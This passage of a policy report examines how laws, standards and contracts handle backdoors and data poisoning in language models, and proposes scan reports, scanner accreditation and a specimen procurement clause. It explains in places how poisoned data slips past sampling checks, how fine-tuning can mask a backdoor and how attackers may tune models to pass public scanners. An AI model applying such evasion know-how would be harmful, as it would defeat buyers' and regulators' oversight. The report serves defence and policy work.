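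The provenance record comes under Article 11. Providers must write technical documentation before they put the system on the market and keep it up to date, according to the European Union's *Article 11*. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, which include:

- where the training data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned it
- any pre-trained systems from other companies, and how the provider changed them
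- the cybersecurity measures in place
- test logs and reports, with dates and the signatures of the people responsible

A report on a backdoor scan would fit under the last item, but Annex IV doesn't require one. Smaller companies may give the Annex IV information on a simplified form.

In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis points out that a record based on the G7 list could help a company meet these duties. It also writes that the Act requires SBOM-type disclosures to organizations that use high-risk systems, but this overstates Annex IV, because the documentation is for regulators and certification bodies. Users receive instructions, which contain much less about the data. If the agency wants the full documentation, it has to ask for it in the contract.

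### What Article 15 requires against poisoning

Article 15 is the only article of the Act that names poisoning, though an introductory recital also mentions it. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning here means an attack on pre-trained components, so the article covers both a backdoor in the firm's base model and poison in the firm's transcripts.

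Article 15 of the AI Act uses the word "detect", so a provider who never looks for poisoning is hard to defend. But the article doesn't specify which scan to run, how often to run it or what result is good enough. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a report on the original proposal, also concludes that the requirement applies to the system as a whole. A provider could therefore argue that it doesn't need to scan the weights if it has controls around the model, such as checking each action before an agent takes it.

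The Omnibus also connects Article 15 to the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions in that law counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. One of the law's recitals mentions data poisoning as a risk to assess, but it doesn't require a backdoor scan either.

### Suppliers, older systems and fines

The provider of a high-risk system often depends on someone else's model. Article 25 will require the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source. It is unclear how this will work when a firm downloads a model from Hugging Face, because the firm accepts a standard license and may never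 have contact with the developer. The Omnibus has nevertheless made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. But if the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and users must comply by August 2, 2030, even if its design has not changed. An agency that bought the example model for benefits decisions in 2026 could therefore use it for almost four years before the Act required any of this documentation.

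Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* gives the maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%, so a firm could be fined for sending a regulator a false provenance record. For small and mid-sized companies, the lower figure is the limit, so a provider with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €600,000 for breaching its duties.

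National authorities would normally supervise the firm, but the Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems made by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order companies to keep data and impose daily penalties until they comply.

### General-purpose models in the EU

Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have had separate duties since August 2, 2025. These would probably apply to the developer of the example's base model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

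- document the model's training, testing and evaluation for regulators, with at least the contents in Annex XI
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand it and meet their own duties
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Annex XI requires developers to document the type and provenance of the data, how they cleaned and filtered it, and any measures to detect unsuitable sources. A developer could describe its poisoning filters in this documentation, but Annex XI doesn't require developers to have such filters.

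The first two duties don't apply to a developer that releases a model under a free and open-source license and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. If the firm in the example uses an open model, the developer may not have to tell it where the training data came from, though a closed model's developer would. The exemption doesn't cover the most capable models, which are classed as having systemic risk, but a model with 8 billion parameters is very unlikely to be one of them.

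Open models still need the public summary. The Commission's template requires developers to name their main datasets and the internet domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10%. The summary could help an investigator confirm that a large website was in the training data, but it would be less useful for tracing 250 poisoned documents on small sites outside the top 10%.

Fine-tuning could make the firm responsible as the developer of a new general-purpose model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on 50,000 transcripts would use a tiny fraction of that.

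Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Developers that don't follow the code have to show the Commission that they comply in some other way.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrective measures (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its evaluators could presumably use this access to look for backdoors, but they are not required to. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Only intentional or negligent breaches can be fined (European Commission, *Article 101*). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

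### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not the product is high-risk. From December 11, 2027, it will require them to draw up a bill of materials. CISA notes that the bill is part of the product's technical documentation, so manufacturers don't have to publish it.

The bill of materials must be machine-readable and cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, the components it uses directly. If the firm sells its model as software, it will probably have to list the base model. But this duty is older than the G7 list and doesn't extend to training data, so the record could leave out the transcripts. It also wouldn't have to name the models the base model was derived from.

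Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have also had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A backdoor in use by an attacker would probably count, but manufacturers can report only what they have found. Breaching the Act's main security requirements can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Federal rules in the United States

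The federal government has published detailed advice on provenance records but has made very little of it mandatory. The G7 list is voluntary, and CISA states that its 2026 update for ordinary software creates no new requirements.

After a 2021 executive order on cybersecurity, the Office of Management and Budget required federal agencies to obtain attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, bills of materials. In these attestations, companies declared that they followed secure development practices. Unlike the technical attestations described earlier, they weren't tied to the hash of a particular file. In January 2026, the Office used memorandum M-26-05 to withdraw this requirement and let agencies decide what to request based on risk. A federal agency buying the example model can still ask for a provenance record, but this policy no longer requires it to.

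Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a software bill of materials. Morgan Lewis writes that the FDA may refuse to accept an application if the bill is inadequate. Companies can't sell the device without approval, so they have a strong incentive to comply. But the statute requires a list of software components and doesn't mention training data or backdoor scans.

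The Commerce Department reduced such a duty in its rule on connected vehicles. It first proposed that importers and carmakers file a bill of materials every year, but companies objected that the information was sensitive. The final rule, which took effect in March 2025, instead requires them to certify that they have checked their supply chains and to keep supporting documents in case the department asks. Those documents can include a bill of materials but don't have to.

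The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, signed in December 2025, deals with AI more directly. Section 1513 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it gets from contractors, covering risks such as data poisoning and tampering, and to add the framework to its procurement rules. Section 1512 requires a department-wide policy on AI security. Neither section prescribes a backdoor scan, and both put the duty on the department, so a contractor has to comply only when its contract includes the requirements.

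### California's training-data law

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 that are available to the public in the state. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning or processing, and the dates of collection. Developers must also disclose whether the data contains personal information and whether they used synthetic data.

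AB 2013 treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a modification that needs its own summary. If the agency were in California and offered the support model to residents, the firm would probably have to describe its 50,000 transcripts, though it could do so in general terms, without a hash or a list of individual sources. The summary would help someone judge how exposed the data was to outsiders but wouldn't identify the exact file. The law doesn't mention poisoning. It also sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably depend on California's general law against unfair business practices.

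### China's standard for generative AI

China has the most detailed rules on checking training data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public and mainly targets services that could influence public opinion.

Providers must sample every data source before collecting from it, and again afterward. If more than 5% of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", they can't use the source. That term covers 29 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations or harm to other people's rights. Providers also need records of where data came from. If a company that sells data can't vouch for its source, quality and safety, the provider must not train on that data.

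An appendix explains how an assessor can check compliance:

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source datasets | 10% of datasets | All follow the license or have authorization |
| Data the provider collected | 1,000 items | All have collection records, such as time and source |
| Purchased data | 10% of transactions | All have a contract, the seller's commitments and a record of the provider's review |
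| Users' inputs | 10% or 1,000 items | All have a record of the user's authorization |
| Training content, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training content, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |

The types of content are text, images, audio and video. For the software check, the standard suggests classification models and a keyword list of at least 10,000 entries, which the provider should update weekly.

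This shows that a regulator can turn scanning into a pass-or-fail test with sample sizes and thresholds. But the thresholds suit common content rather than rare poison. Suppose the firm's transcripts had to pass the manual check and 90 of them were poisoned, the number that was enough for Sanderson and colleagues. A sample of 4,000 would contain about seven of the 90. Even if the reviewers recognized and rejected all seven, 99.8% of the sample would pass. If a pre-training dataset had 250 poisoned documents among a billion, a sample of 4,000 would have a 0.1% chance of including any of them. The software check would cover about 25 of the 250, but a list of banned words wouldn't flag a meaningless trigger phrase.

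The standard also requires providers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal promptly with any they find. To pass this part of the assessment, a provider must have both a technical plan for detecting and handling backdoors and records showing that it carried out the plan. But the standard doesn't specify a scanner, the types of backdoor to look for or an acceptable error rate, and "regularly" could mean weekly or yearly, so a provider could pass by running one weak scan and filing the result.

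Its suggested remedies, which include fine-tuning the model and machine unlearning (trying to remove something a model has learned), also need caution. Training on clean data can deactivate a backdoor without eliminating it, so a provider that relies on fine-tuning should retest the trigger afterward and again after any later training.

GB/T standards are recommended and carry no penalties of their own. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consulting firm, notes that such standards become obligations in practice when regulators refer to them. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft, describes the requirements as practical support for the binding Interim Measures of 2023. Under those measures, providers of services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and authorities can issue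 warnings, order corrections or suspend a service.

CSET, the Georgetown University research center that translated the standard, considers it unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast its AI companies compete and release models. A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers pre-training and fine-tuning data. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is CSET's translation of a draft, because CSET had not found the full final text in public.

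### The UK code and other voluntary standards

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on January 31, 2025. ETSI, a European standards organization, turned it into a technical specification later that year and then into a European standard, EN 304 223.

The code directs developers who use public data to record where each part came from, such as the web address, and when they obtained it, because they will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If somebody later reports that an attacker altered a website during a particular week, the developer can check whether it collected the page that week. The EU's public summary is not detailed enough for this check.

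The code also says developers should publish hashes of the model components they share, so users can check their copies. It calls for security testing before release but doesn't specify a backdoor scan. There is no fine for ignoring the code or the ETSI standard, but a buyer can make either binding by writing it into a contract.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, offers a framework closer to an audit program. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends an independent assessment at least once a year and another after significant changes. It also recommends that developers keep evidence linking each model version to its training data and to the systems that use it. This would help an auditor confirm that the firm's scan report belongs to the model the agency is running. The guidelines mention adversarial testing but let the assessor choose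 the method.

### Contract clauses

Even where the law doesn't require a record or a scan, a buyer can make one a condition of signing. Lawyers at Foley advise manufacturers that buy AI systems to include six kinds of provision in their contracts. The table applies them to the agency's contract with the firm.

| Provision | What Foley recommends | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | Minimum contents, including models, datasets and outside services | The firm lists its base model and transcript file |
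| Provenance package | Origin, training history, validation and security tests | The firm supplies its fine-tuning record and any scan reports |
| Updates | New records after retraining or a change of data or components, with notice before a material change affects a live system | The firm tells the agency before it delivers version 1.1 |
| Accountability | A promise that records are accurate, notice of compromised parts, and audit rights | The firm reports a backdoor in its base model and lets the agency investigate |
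| Flow-down | The supplier gets the same information from its own suppliers | The firm asks the base model's developer for its data sources |
| Evidence | Rules on accuracy, retention and independent verification | The firm keeps the exact transcripts and weights |

Some suppliers won't want to reveal their data. Foley suggests alternatives, such as review by an outside security company, disclosure under stricter confidentiality terms, or escrow, in which a neutral party holds the material. Outside review suits the example well because the reviewer could search the transcripts for poison without showing customers' messages to the agency.

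The flow-down provision is the hardest to fulfill. The developer of an open-weight model offers everyone the same license and has little reason to negotiate with one firm. The firm could promise to pass on whatever the developer publishes, but it shouldn't promise information it can't get.

Foley also warns that a supplier's own declaration may not be strong enough evidence for major litigation or a regulator's investigation, which is a good reason to negotiate audit and retention terms at the start.

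Foley's advice includes security testing in the provenance package but doesn't single out backdoor scans, so a firm could comply with a general clause on security testing by scanning its files for malware. The penalty for a breach also depends on the contract. If the agency wants to return the model, withhold payment or recover the cost of an investigation, the contract should give it that right.

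### Three different duties

The table separates the duties to document a model or its data, to guard against poisoning, and to run a specified scan for backdoors. No law or standard in the table requires a specified scan. China's standard comes closest because it requires inspections for backdoors, but it lets the provider choose the method and the pass mark.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Document | Guard against poisoning | Run a specified backdoor scan |
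|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes, where appropriate | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Yes, with less for open-source models | Not by name | No |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Bill of materials from December 2027 | Yes, software components | As part of the risk assessment | No |
| G7 list and CISA's minimum elements | Voluntary | Recommended | No duty | No |
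| US medical device law | In force | Yes, software components | Not by name | No |
| US defense authorization act, 2026 | In force; duty falls on the department | Depends on contract rules | Yes, through the framework | No |
| California AB 2013 | In force | Yes, a public summary | No | No |
| China's GB/T 45654-2025 | In effect; a recommended standard | Yes | Yes, including regular backdoor inspections | No |
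| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Recommended | Recommended | No |
| Private contract | Binding once signed | If agreed | If agreed | Only if the contract specifies one |

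## Setting and enforcing a requirement

A buyer who wants a particular backdoor scan has to write the requirement and then check whether the seller met it. Hosting platforms, regulators and the buyer's own servers can also check a model and block it, and investigators can examine it after an incident. The payment card industry has required scans for malware and security flaws for years, and its results suggest that companies find it easier to install a control than to maintain it.

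### Where someone can refuse a model

| Point | Who checks | Evidence | What refusal means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload to a model hub | Hosting platform | The files and the model's page | The platform blocks, labels or removes the model |
| Entry to the market | Regulator or certification body | Technical documentation, sometimes tests | The seller can't sell the product or has to withdraw it |
| Public purchase | Buying agency | Provenance record, scan reports, its own scans | The agency rejects the bid or the delivery |
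| Loading into a production system | Software on the buyer's servers | Hashes, digital signatures, signed records | The model doesn't start |
| Investigation after an incident | Security team, regulator or court expert | Stored weights and data, logs, old scan reports | The agency shuts the model down and may claim its money back |

A hosting platform can stop a poisoned model before anyone downloads it. TrendAI's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* proposes that platforms enforce digital signatures, require complete metadata, scan uploads for malware and keep a permanent log of every upload, change and deletion. Scanning every model for backdoors would be much harder. If each scan took 20 minutes, roughly BAIT's time for the example model, one machine would need about 125 years to scan Hugging Face's 3.3 million public repositories. A false positive rate of 1% would produce about 33,000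 false alarms. These figures are only a rough guide, because many of those repositories hold models that BAIT can't scan, but a platform would have to start with the most popular models. It should also label a flagged model and let the developer appeal before blocking it.

A regulator's refusal has the widest effect because it applies to every buyer. But regulators mostly read documents, and they may never see the version of a model that a particular customer receives.

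The agency has the most influence during the purchase, because it hasn't paid yet. It can ask for documents that no law requires and scan the delivered weights itself.

After an incident, investigators depend on the records people kept. If the firm deleted its transcripts, nobody can establish whether the poison came from them. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends tamper-evident logs for model storage. These logs could show whether an insider replaced the weights. Refusing the model at this stage means taking a running service offline, so the agency needs a fallback.

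### A cluster that refused a signed model

Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes software that makes the fourth check automatically. It runs on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of servers that share the work of running applications, with no connection to the outside. Before the cluster loads a model, it checks that:

1. the weights come from an internal store, and the request identifies them by their hash
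2. the operator of the cluster signed them
3. they come with a bill of materials that the operator also signed
4. the bill declares one of two permitted licenses, Apache 2.0 or MIT

The cluster refused to load one test model because its bill of materials declared a different license, GPL version 3. The model had a valid signature from the trusted key, so it would have passed if the cluster had checked only the source and the signature.

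The agency could use the same mechanism to require scan reports, although the refusal had nothing to do with poisoning. Its servers could refuse any model without a signed report that matches the hash of the weights, names an accepted scanner and is recent enough. The servers would check only the report, so a model with a false report would get through.

Mikhalev also tests the gate. Every day, and after every change, the cluster receives one acceptable model and six with planted faults, such as a missing signature or bill of materials. It has to refuse each of the six for the right reason. The agency could add a model with an out-of-date scan report to such a test.

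### Proof that a scan took place

A scan report is useful as evidence only if it is tied to a particular file. It should contain:

- the hash of every weight file scanned
- the scanner's name, version and settings, including any language model it uses
- the date of the catalogue of known poisoned items
- the types of backdoor covered, and anything left out
- the detailed scores as well as the overall result
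- the date and the digital signature of whoever ran the scan

The hash prevents the firm from reusing an old report for a new version. The card industry's equivalent, a scan attestation, is shorter. According to Qualys' *PCI Report*, it identifies the customer and the scanning company, gives the overall status and covers components that were out of scope. Covering out-of-scope components matters for models too, because a firm could scan only the base model and then describe its finished product as scanned.

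TrendAI has proposed including such results in the provenance record. Its Model Artifact Trust Standard would build on SPDX 3.0 and cover the origin of the training data, a full list of dependencies, hashes of the weights, the fine-tuning history and evidence from behavioral tests. That evidence includes a summary of tests for triggers, which the G7 list lacks. The proposal doesn't set a pass mark or specify which scanner details to record, so a buyer would still have to add the list above. TrendAI also sells a security platform that it recommends for the same problem.

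A signature on the report shows who issued it but not whether they ran the scanner. Repeating randomly chosen scans can help check this, but only if the report includes a result that is hard to guess. Most models are presumably clean, so an invented "no backdoor found" would usually match the repeat scan. For BAIT, the report could include the highest Q-score and the text that produced it, which should be nearly the same in a second run on the same files with the same prompts. For scanners that sample at random, the report should include the random seed, the number that lets someone else reproduce the sampling.

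The agency can make a scan score even harder to fabricate by choosing BAIT's 20 harmless prompts itself, after the firm has committed to a hash of the finished weights. The firm would then have to run the scanner to learn the score.

Suppose the agency has 200 models and suppliers invented the reports for ten of them. Repeating the scans for 20 randomly chosen models would have about a 66% chance of including at least one invented report. At 20 minutes per scan, this would take under seven hours of computing. Repeating all 200 scans would take about 67 hours but may be simpler than sampling. Sampling saves more computing time when models are larger or scanners are slower.

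### Accrediting the scanning firms

Even an honestly run scan is unreliable if the scanner is poor. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which applies to businesses that handle card payments, shows one way to handle this. According to Alert Logic, these businesses must have an approved vendor scan their internet-facing systems for security flaws at least once every three months. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Approved Scanning Vendors* states that the council tests each vendor's scanning tool before listing the company and re-approves vendors every year.

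The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements for Approved Scanning Vendors* (2017) requires an independent laboratory to test each tool annually. If a vendor hasn't passed 30 days after its renewal date, its entry on the public list turns red, and after 90 days the council removes the entry. Vendors may not scan companies that they control or have invested in, and they must disclose in the report if the customer uses the vendor's security products. They must keep their scan results for at least three years, and the council can audit them at any time.

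Approval applies to the tool as well as the company. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC ASV Resource Guide* (2024) warns that a scan by an approved vendor doesn't count if the vendor used a product other than the approved one. Under the guide, a scan passes if the report contains no flaw ranked medium or high.

No comparable scheme seems to exist for backdoor scanners. To start one, a laboratory would need a set of backdoored and clean models, and wouldn't tell the vendor which were which. With 30 backdoored models and a pass mark of 24, a scanner that detects 90% of such backdoors would pass about 97% of the time, while one that detects 60% would pass about 2% of the time. The laboratory would need about 300 clean models to confirm a false positive rate of 1%.

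The laboratory would need new test models each year, or vendors could learn to recognize them. It should also submit some of them disguised as ordinary customers' jobs, because vendors may work more carefully when they know they are being tested. The laboratory can plant only the kinds of backdoor it knows about, so accreditation would provide little evidence that a vendor can detect new ones.

### Closed models

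An agency that uses a model through an online service doesn't have the weights, so it can't hash or scan them. Some scanners work through such a service, but the rest need the weights. Those scanners have to be run by the developer, or by an outside auditor on the developer's computers so that the weights can stay there.

The auditor first has to find out which models exist. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends getting a complete list of the models the developer built or changed during the audit period and comparing it with the training job logs. A training run missing from the list could have produced a model that nobody scanned. The auditor then picks a sample of models and checks the test records for each one. Under the guidelines, auditors also check that the developer signs and validates weights before deployment and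 tests for poisoning, but the guidelines don't set a detection rate.

A developer could still have one model audited and serve another. The US government's procurement advice addresses a similar problem with cloud software. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), a memorandum issued in January 2026, tells agencies in a footnote that if they ask for a bill of materials for a cloud platform, they should specify the environment that is actually running. A contract for a closed model should likewise require the hash of the model in service, advance notice of any change and a new scan after each change. The agency can't check that hash itself, so it has to rely on the auditor or on hardware that can sign a statement about which model it is running.

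### Choices in drafting

Whoever writes the requirement must first choose between naming a tool and setting a performance standard. PCI DSS does both in its rule on malware. According to WithPCI's *5.3.2 The anti-malware solution(s)*, an unofficial copy of the text, a company can combine periodic and real-time scans or continuously analyze how its systems behave. Alternatively, it can meet the objective that "Malware cannot complete execution." An equivalent objective for models, that no backdoor can activate, would be impossible to verify. A workable performance standard would set a minimum detection rate and a maximum false positive rate on a laboratory's test models.

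Until such a laboratory exists, naming tools is more practical, because anyone can check whether the firm used them. Named tools go out of date, so they should go in a schedule that the agency can update without renegotiating the rest of the contract.

A threshold can limit which models need a scan. A model's use is a better basis for it than size, since Souly and colleagues found large models about as easy to poison as small ones. A model that decides on benefits or can send email should be scanned even if it is small, while one that suggests titles for internal documents may not need it. PCI DSS similarly exempts system components from its anti-malware requirement if a company has evaluated them as not at risk, but the company has to repeat the evaluation periodically (WithPCI, *5.2.1 An anti-malware solution(s) is deployed on all system components*). A model should lose its exemption if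 the agency later connects it to other software.

The contract must also state when the firm has to scan again. Any fine-tuning makes the old report obsolete, and an updated catalogue may include something the firm missed. The firm could repeat the quick checks for known hashes and phrases after every catalogue update, and run full scans only for new model versions and major scanner releases.

PCI DSS requires malware definitions to update automatically, and assessors check the logs to confirm that they do, according to WithPCI's *5.3.1 The anti-malware solution(s) is kept current via automatic updates*. But requirement 5.3.2.1, as WithPCI reproduces it, lets each company set the frequency of periodic scans through its own risk analysis. A seller with the same freedom would be tempted to scan infrequently, so the agency should set a minimum frequency.

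Liability after a clean scan is harder to settle. Full immunity would reward a firm for choosing the weakest scanner on the list. But if finding poisoning later automatically proved that the firm had broken the rules, honest scanning would give it no protection. The card industry has leaned toward the second position. Vijayan (2015) reports that when breached companies claimed they had complied, the PCI council rejected those claims on the grounds that a fully compliant company can't be breached. A fairer rule for models would protect a firm from damages if it ran the agreed scans and reported every result, but would still require it to repair or replace the model. A firm that hid a flag or invented a report would lose that protection.

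### Who keeps the catalogue

A requirement to check for known poisoned models needs a catalogue of them, and nobody has established one for backdoored weights. TrendAI proposes an international network for sharing AI threats, modeled on public catalogues of software flaws. It would cover model backdoors and data poisoning, and would accept reports from researchers and companies.

Whoever runs the catalogue must decide what evidence is enough for an entry. A listing could ruin a small developer, and scanners raise false alarms, so a flag from one scanner shouldn't be enough. A reasonable test would be whether independent researchers can reproduce the trigger's effect in the suspect model but not in a clean version of it. Developers should be able to reply and appeal. A public body or a nonprofit would be a better choice to run the catalogue than a company that sells scanners, which could gain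 from listing the attacks its own product detects.

Each entry for a base model should also name the known models derived from it, since their hashes will differ.

Publishing an entry's model hash gives attackers little help. Publishing the trigger lets the firm search its transcripts for it, but also lets anyone activate the backdoor in copies of the poisoned model still in use. The operator could tell hosting platforms and affected developers first and publish the trigger after a fixed period, such as 30 days. It could also publish a hash of the trigger immediately, for the firm to compare with the hashes of all the short phrases in its transcripts. This would hide only long triggers, because anyone could find a one-token trigger within seconds by hashing all 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary.

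### What happened with card payments

Verizon assesses companies against PCI DSS and publishes the results. The table, from its *2024 Payment Security Report*, shows the share of organizations that fully met each requirement at an interim check several months before their annual assessment. Nearly all had passed an earlier assessment.

| Requirement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Install antivirus software | 94.3% | 93.8% |
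| Maintain antivirus software | 91.4% | 84.6% |
| Everything on malware | 88.2% | 79.4% |
| Run network vulnerability scans | 71.4% | 61.5% |
| All 12 main requirements | 32.4% | 14.3% |

The percentages fit samples of about 34 organizations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, so the decline in the malware row could easily be chance. Verizon also attributes part of the overall decline to the work of switching to a new version of the standard. The mix of companies in the sample also affects the figures. Full compliance rose from 27.9% in 2019 to 43.4% in 2020, which Verizon's *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (2022) attributes largely to a bigger share of data from the Asia-Pacific region.

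The differences between the rows are more informative. In both years, more organizations had installed antivirus software than maintained it, and far fewer kept up their vulnerability scans. Verizon observes that most organizations do only what the standard explicitly requires and often produce the minimum evidence to save money. A model seller could likewise scan version 1.0 carefully and forget to scan version 1.3.

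The evidence that compliance prevents breaches is suggestive but weak. In 2010, Verizon found breached organizations 50% less likely to comply than its ordinary clients (Prince, 2010, *Verizon*). Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that none of the nearly 300 card breaches the company investigated between 2010 and 2016 involved a fully compliant organization. About half of the companies it assessed in 2015 and 2016 were fully compliant, so zero out of nearly 300 is striking. But investigators look harder after a breach than before one, and they are likely to find at least one of the many required controls missing. Careful companies may also be better at both complying and avoiding breaches. None of these figures isolates the effect of malware scans.

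### What happened with federal software

The US government's attestation requirement for software suppliers lasted until January 2026. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* reports that CISA developed a common attestation form in 2024, received 110 sets of comments before finalizing it, and that agencies began using it. In the memorandum ending the requirement, Office of Management and Budget director Vought called the requirement's processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware.

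The memorandum contains no figures on what the form cost or whether it made software safer, so it can't establish that the policy failed, but it shows how vulnerable a requirement is without measured results. An agency that requires backdoor scans should record the number of scans, flags and confirmed backdoors from the start, as well as the hours spent on false alarms.

Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the withdrawal as a move away from a single government-wide approach. The drawback is that a small supplier may now face different demands from each agency. *SBOM Regs Rolled Back* reports that industry was divided. Tim Mackey of the software security company Black Duck said the change also effectively removed the software assurance parts of the 2021 executive order.

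### Arguments for and against a mandatory scan

Sellers with the most to hide have the most reason to skip a voluntary scan. A requirement covers them too, and it leaves evidence for investigators. Nobody knows today how common poisoned models are, but a few years of standardized reports under a requirement would give a first estimate, at least for backdoors that scanners can detect.

Critics can reply that sellers will file reports only to meet the requirement and that buyers will read a clean result as a guarantee. The card industry's results make the first worry realistic. Repeat scans and secret test models would help, but a buyer who won't pay for them should expect reports that are only a formality. The second problem is easier to limit, because the contract can prohibit the seller from claiming that its model has no backdoor and require it to list what the scanners don't cover.

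Cost is a serious objection for volunteers but much less so for companies. Twenty minutes of computing is a minor expense for a firm that sells to the government, though investigating a flagged model could take days. Someone who shares a model for free has no revenue to cover that work and may stop publishing. The duty should therefore fall on whoever sells the model or puts it into service. Hosting platforms could scan popular free models and publish the results, so that buyers don't each have to repeat the work.

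Developers may also worry about exposing trade secrets. That is a good reason to restrict who sees their training data, but a weak reason to refuse a scan. A scan report contains hashes, settings and scores, which reveal very little about how someone built the model. The training data is more sensitive, but the outside review that Foley suggests would keep it confidential.

The hardest objection is that attackers can test their models against a public scanner until the models pass. Keeping the scanner secret would slow attackers down, but outside researchers couldn't measure its errors, and it might leak anyway. A better compromise is to publish the method and keep the laboratory's test models secret. Attackers can still prepare for the published method, though in the few tests so far, hiding a backdoor from a scanner usually made the backdoor less reliable. Rescanning stored models also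 forces attackers to evade later scanners as well as today's.

### A specimen clause

The agency could include the following clause in its contract for the example model.

1. With each version of the Model, the Supplier shall deliver a signed provenance record that gives the hash of every file, the exact base model and the hash of each fine-tuning dataset. The Supplier shall mark anything it does not know as unknown.
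2. Before delivery, the Supplier shall scan the base model and the finished Model for backdoors as Schedule 1 specifies.
3. The Supplier shall deliver a signed report of each scan, with the hash of the scanned files, the scanner's version and settings, the catalogue date, the detailed scores and every flag.
4. A flag is not in itself a breach. The Supplier shall investigate each flag and send its findings to the Agency before delivery.
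5. The Agency or its auditor may repeat any scan. The Supplier shall keep the weights, fine-tuning data and scan logs until three years after the contract ends.
6. After any change to the weights, the Supplier shall provide a new record and new scans. Within ten working days of a catalogue update, it shall check the Model, the base model and the fine-tuning data against the new entries.
7. The Supplier shall notify the Agency within three working days of learning of a suspected backdoor in the Model or in any model from which it derives.
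8. If the Supplier breaches this clause, the Agency may reject the Model, withhold payment and recover the cost of an investigation. If a backdoor comes to light although the Supplier has complied, the Supplier shall repair or replace the Model or refund the remaining fees, but it owes no damages under this clause.

Schedule 1 contains the technical details. For this model, it could require BAIT on both the base model and the finished product, and treat a Q-score above 0.9 as a flag. It could also require activation-matched fine-tuning on the finished product, with the base model as the anchor. That method only ranks prompts, so the schedule would have to define a follow-up, such as having a named reviewer examine the 20 highest-ranked groups of prompts. The schedule also has to name a catalogue. Until a public one exists, the agency could maintain its own dated list of published reports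 for this purpose.

| What the firm does | Result |
|---|---|
| Lists the hash of the pre-training data as unknown | Complies |
| States that the pre-training data is clean, with no evidence | Breach: it should have written "unknown" |
| Reports a Q-score of 0.93, investigates and explains it before delivery | Complies; the agency decides whether to accept the model |
| Omits the same score from its report | Breach |
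| Supplies a clean malware scan and nothing else | Breach: a malware scan doesn't look for backdoors |
| Delivers version 1.1 with the report for version 1.0 | Breach: the hashes don't match |
| Deletes the transcripts after six months to save space | Breach |
| Completes every scan, then reports a newly discovered backdoor within two days | Complies, but has to repair, replace or refund |

Some cases would need judgment. If the agency repeats a scan and gets a Q-score of 0.41 where the firm reported 0.42, different hardware probably explains the gap. If the agency gets 0.85, the firm should have to produce its scan logs, because either the settings differed or someone invented the number.
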